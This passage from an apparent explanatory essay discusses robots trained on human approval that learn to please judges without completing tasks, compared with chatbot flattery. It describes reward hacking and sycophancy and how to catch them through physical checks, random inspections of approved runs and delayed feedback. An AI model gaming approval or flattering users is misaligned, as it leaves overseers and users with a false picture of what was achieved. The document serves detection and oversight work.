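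Flattery carries over less directly to robots. A robot arm can't praise people's ideas, although a robot that talks could. Many robot tasks also have measurable results, such as whether the cup is on the table, while there may be no agreed measure of good advice. This makes it easier to catch a robot that pleases people without doing its job.

However, the consequences can be harder to undo with robots. OpenAI could go back to an earlier version of GPT‑4o, but restoring a robot's old software doesn't repair anything the robot has broken. Robots also usually have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so a fault that appears once in ten thousand attempts may not show up before the robot is in people's homes.

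### Checking what really happened

If the judges can't see the failure, the most reliable remedy is to check the result another way. A scale can detect whether a plate is on the shelf, and a person can look under the cupboard. Wen and colleagues' comparison is the strongest quantitative evidence for this, although they could check every answer automatically. A physical check covers only what its designers thought to measure, so it may miss that the robot knocked over a vase on the way to putting the plate on the right shelf.

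Developers can check a random sample of approved runs instead of every run. If 20% of the runs that a crowd approved were really failures, inspecting 20 of those approved runs would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 2% were failures, 20 inspections would find one about a third of the time, and it would take about 150 to have a 95% chance. The inspector must look at the room itself, since someone watching the same video would make the same mistake as the crowd.

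Asking for feedback later can reveal failures that take time to appear. For example, someone may praise a robot for clearing the table, then discover the next morning that it threw away their keys. But fewer people will answer a day later, and those who do may be the ones with complaints. The robot will also have done many other things by then, which makes it harder to tell what the feedback refers to. Waiting doesn't help if nobody discovers the failure.

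Inspections and delayed answers are probably too slow to provide all the feedback a robot needs, but developers can use them to check whether the quick feedback is trustworthy. If approval keeps rising while the success rate in random inspections stays the same, developers should stop training on that approval until they know what the judges are missing.
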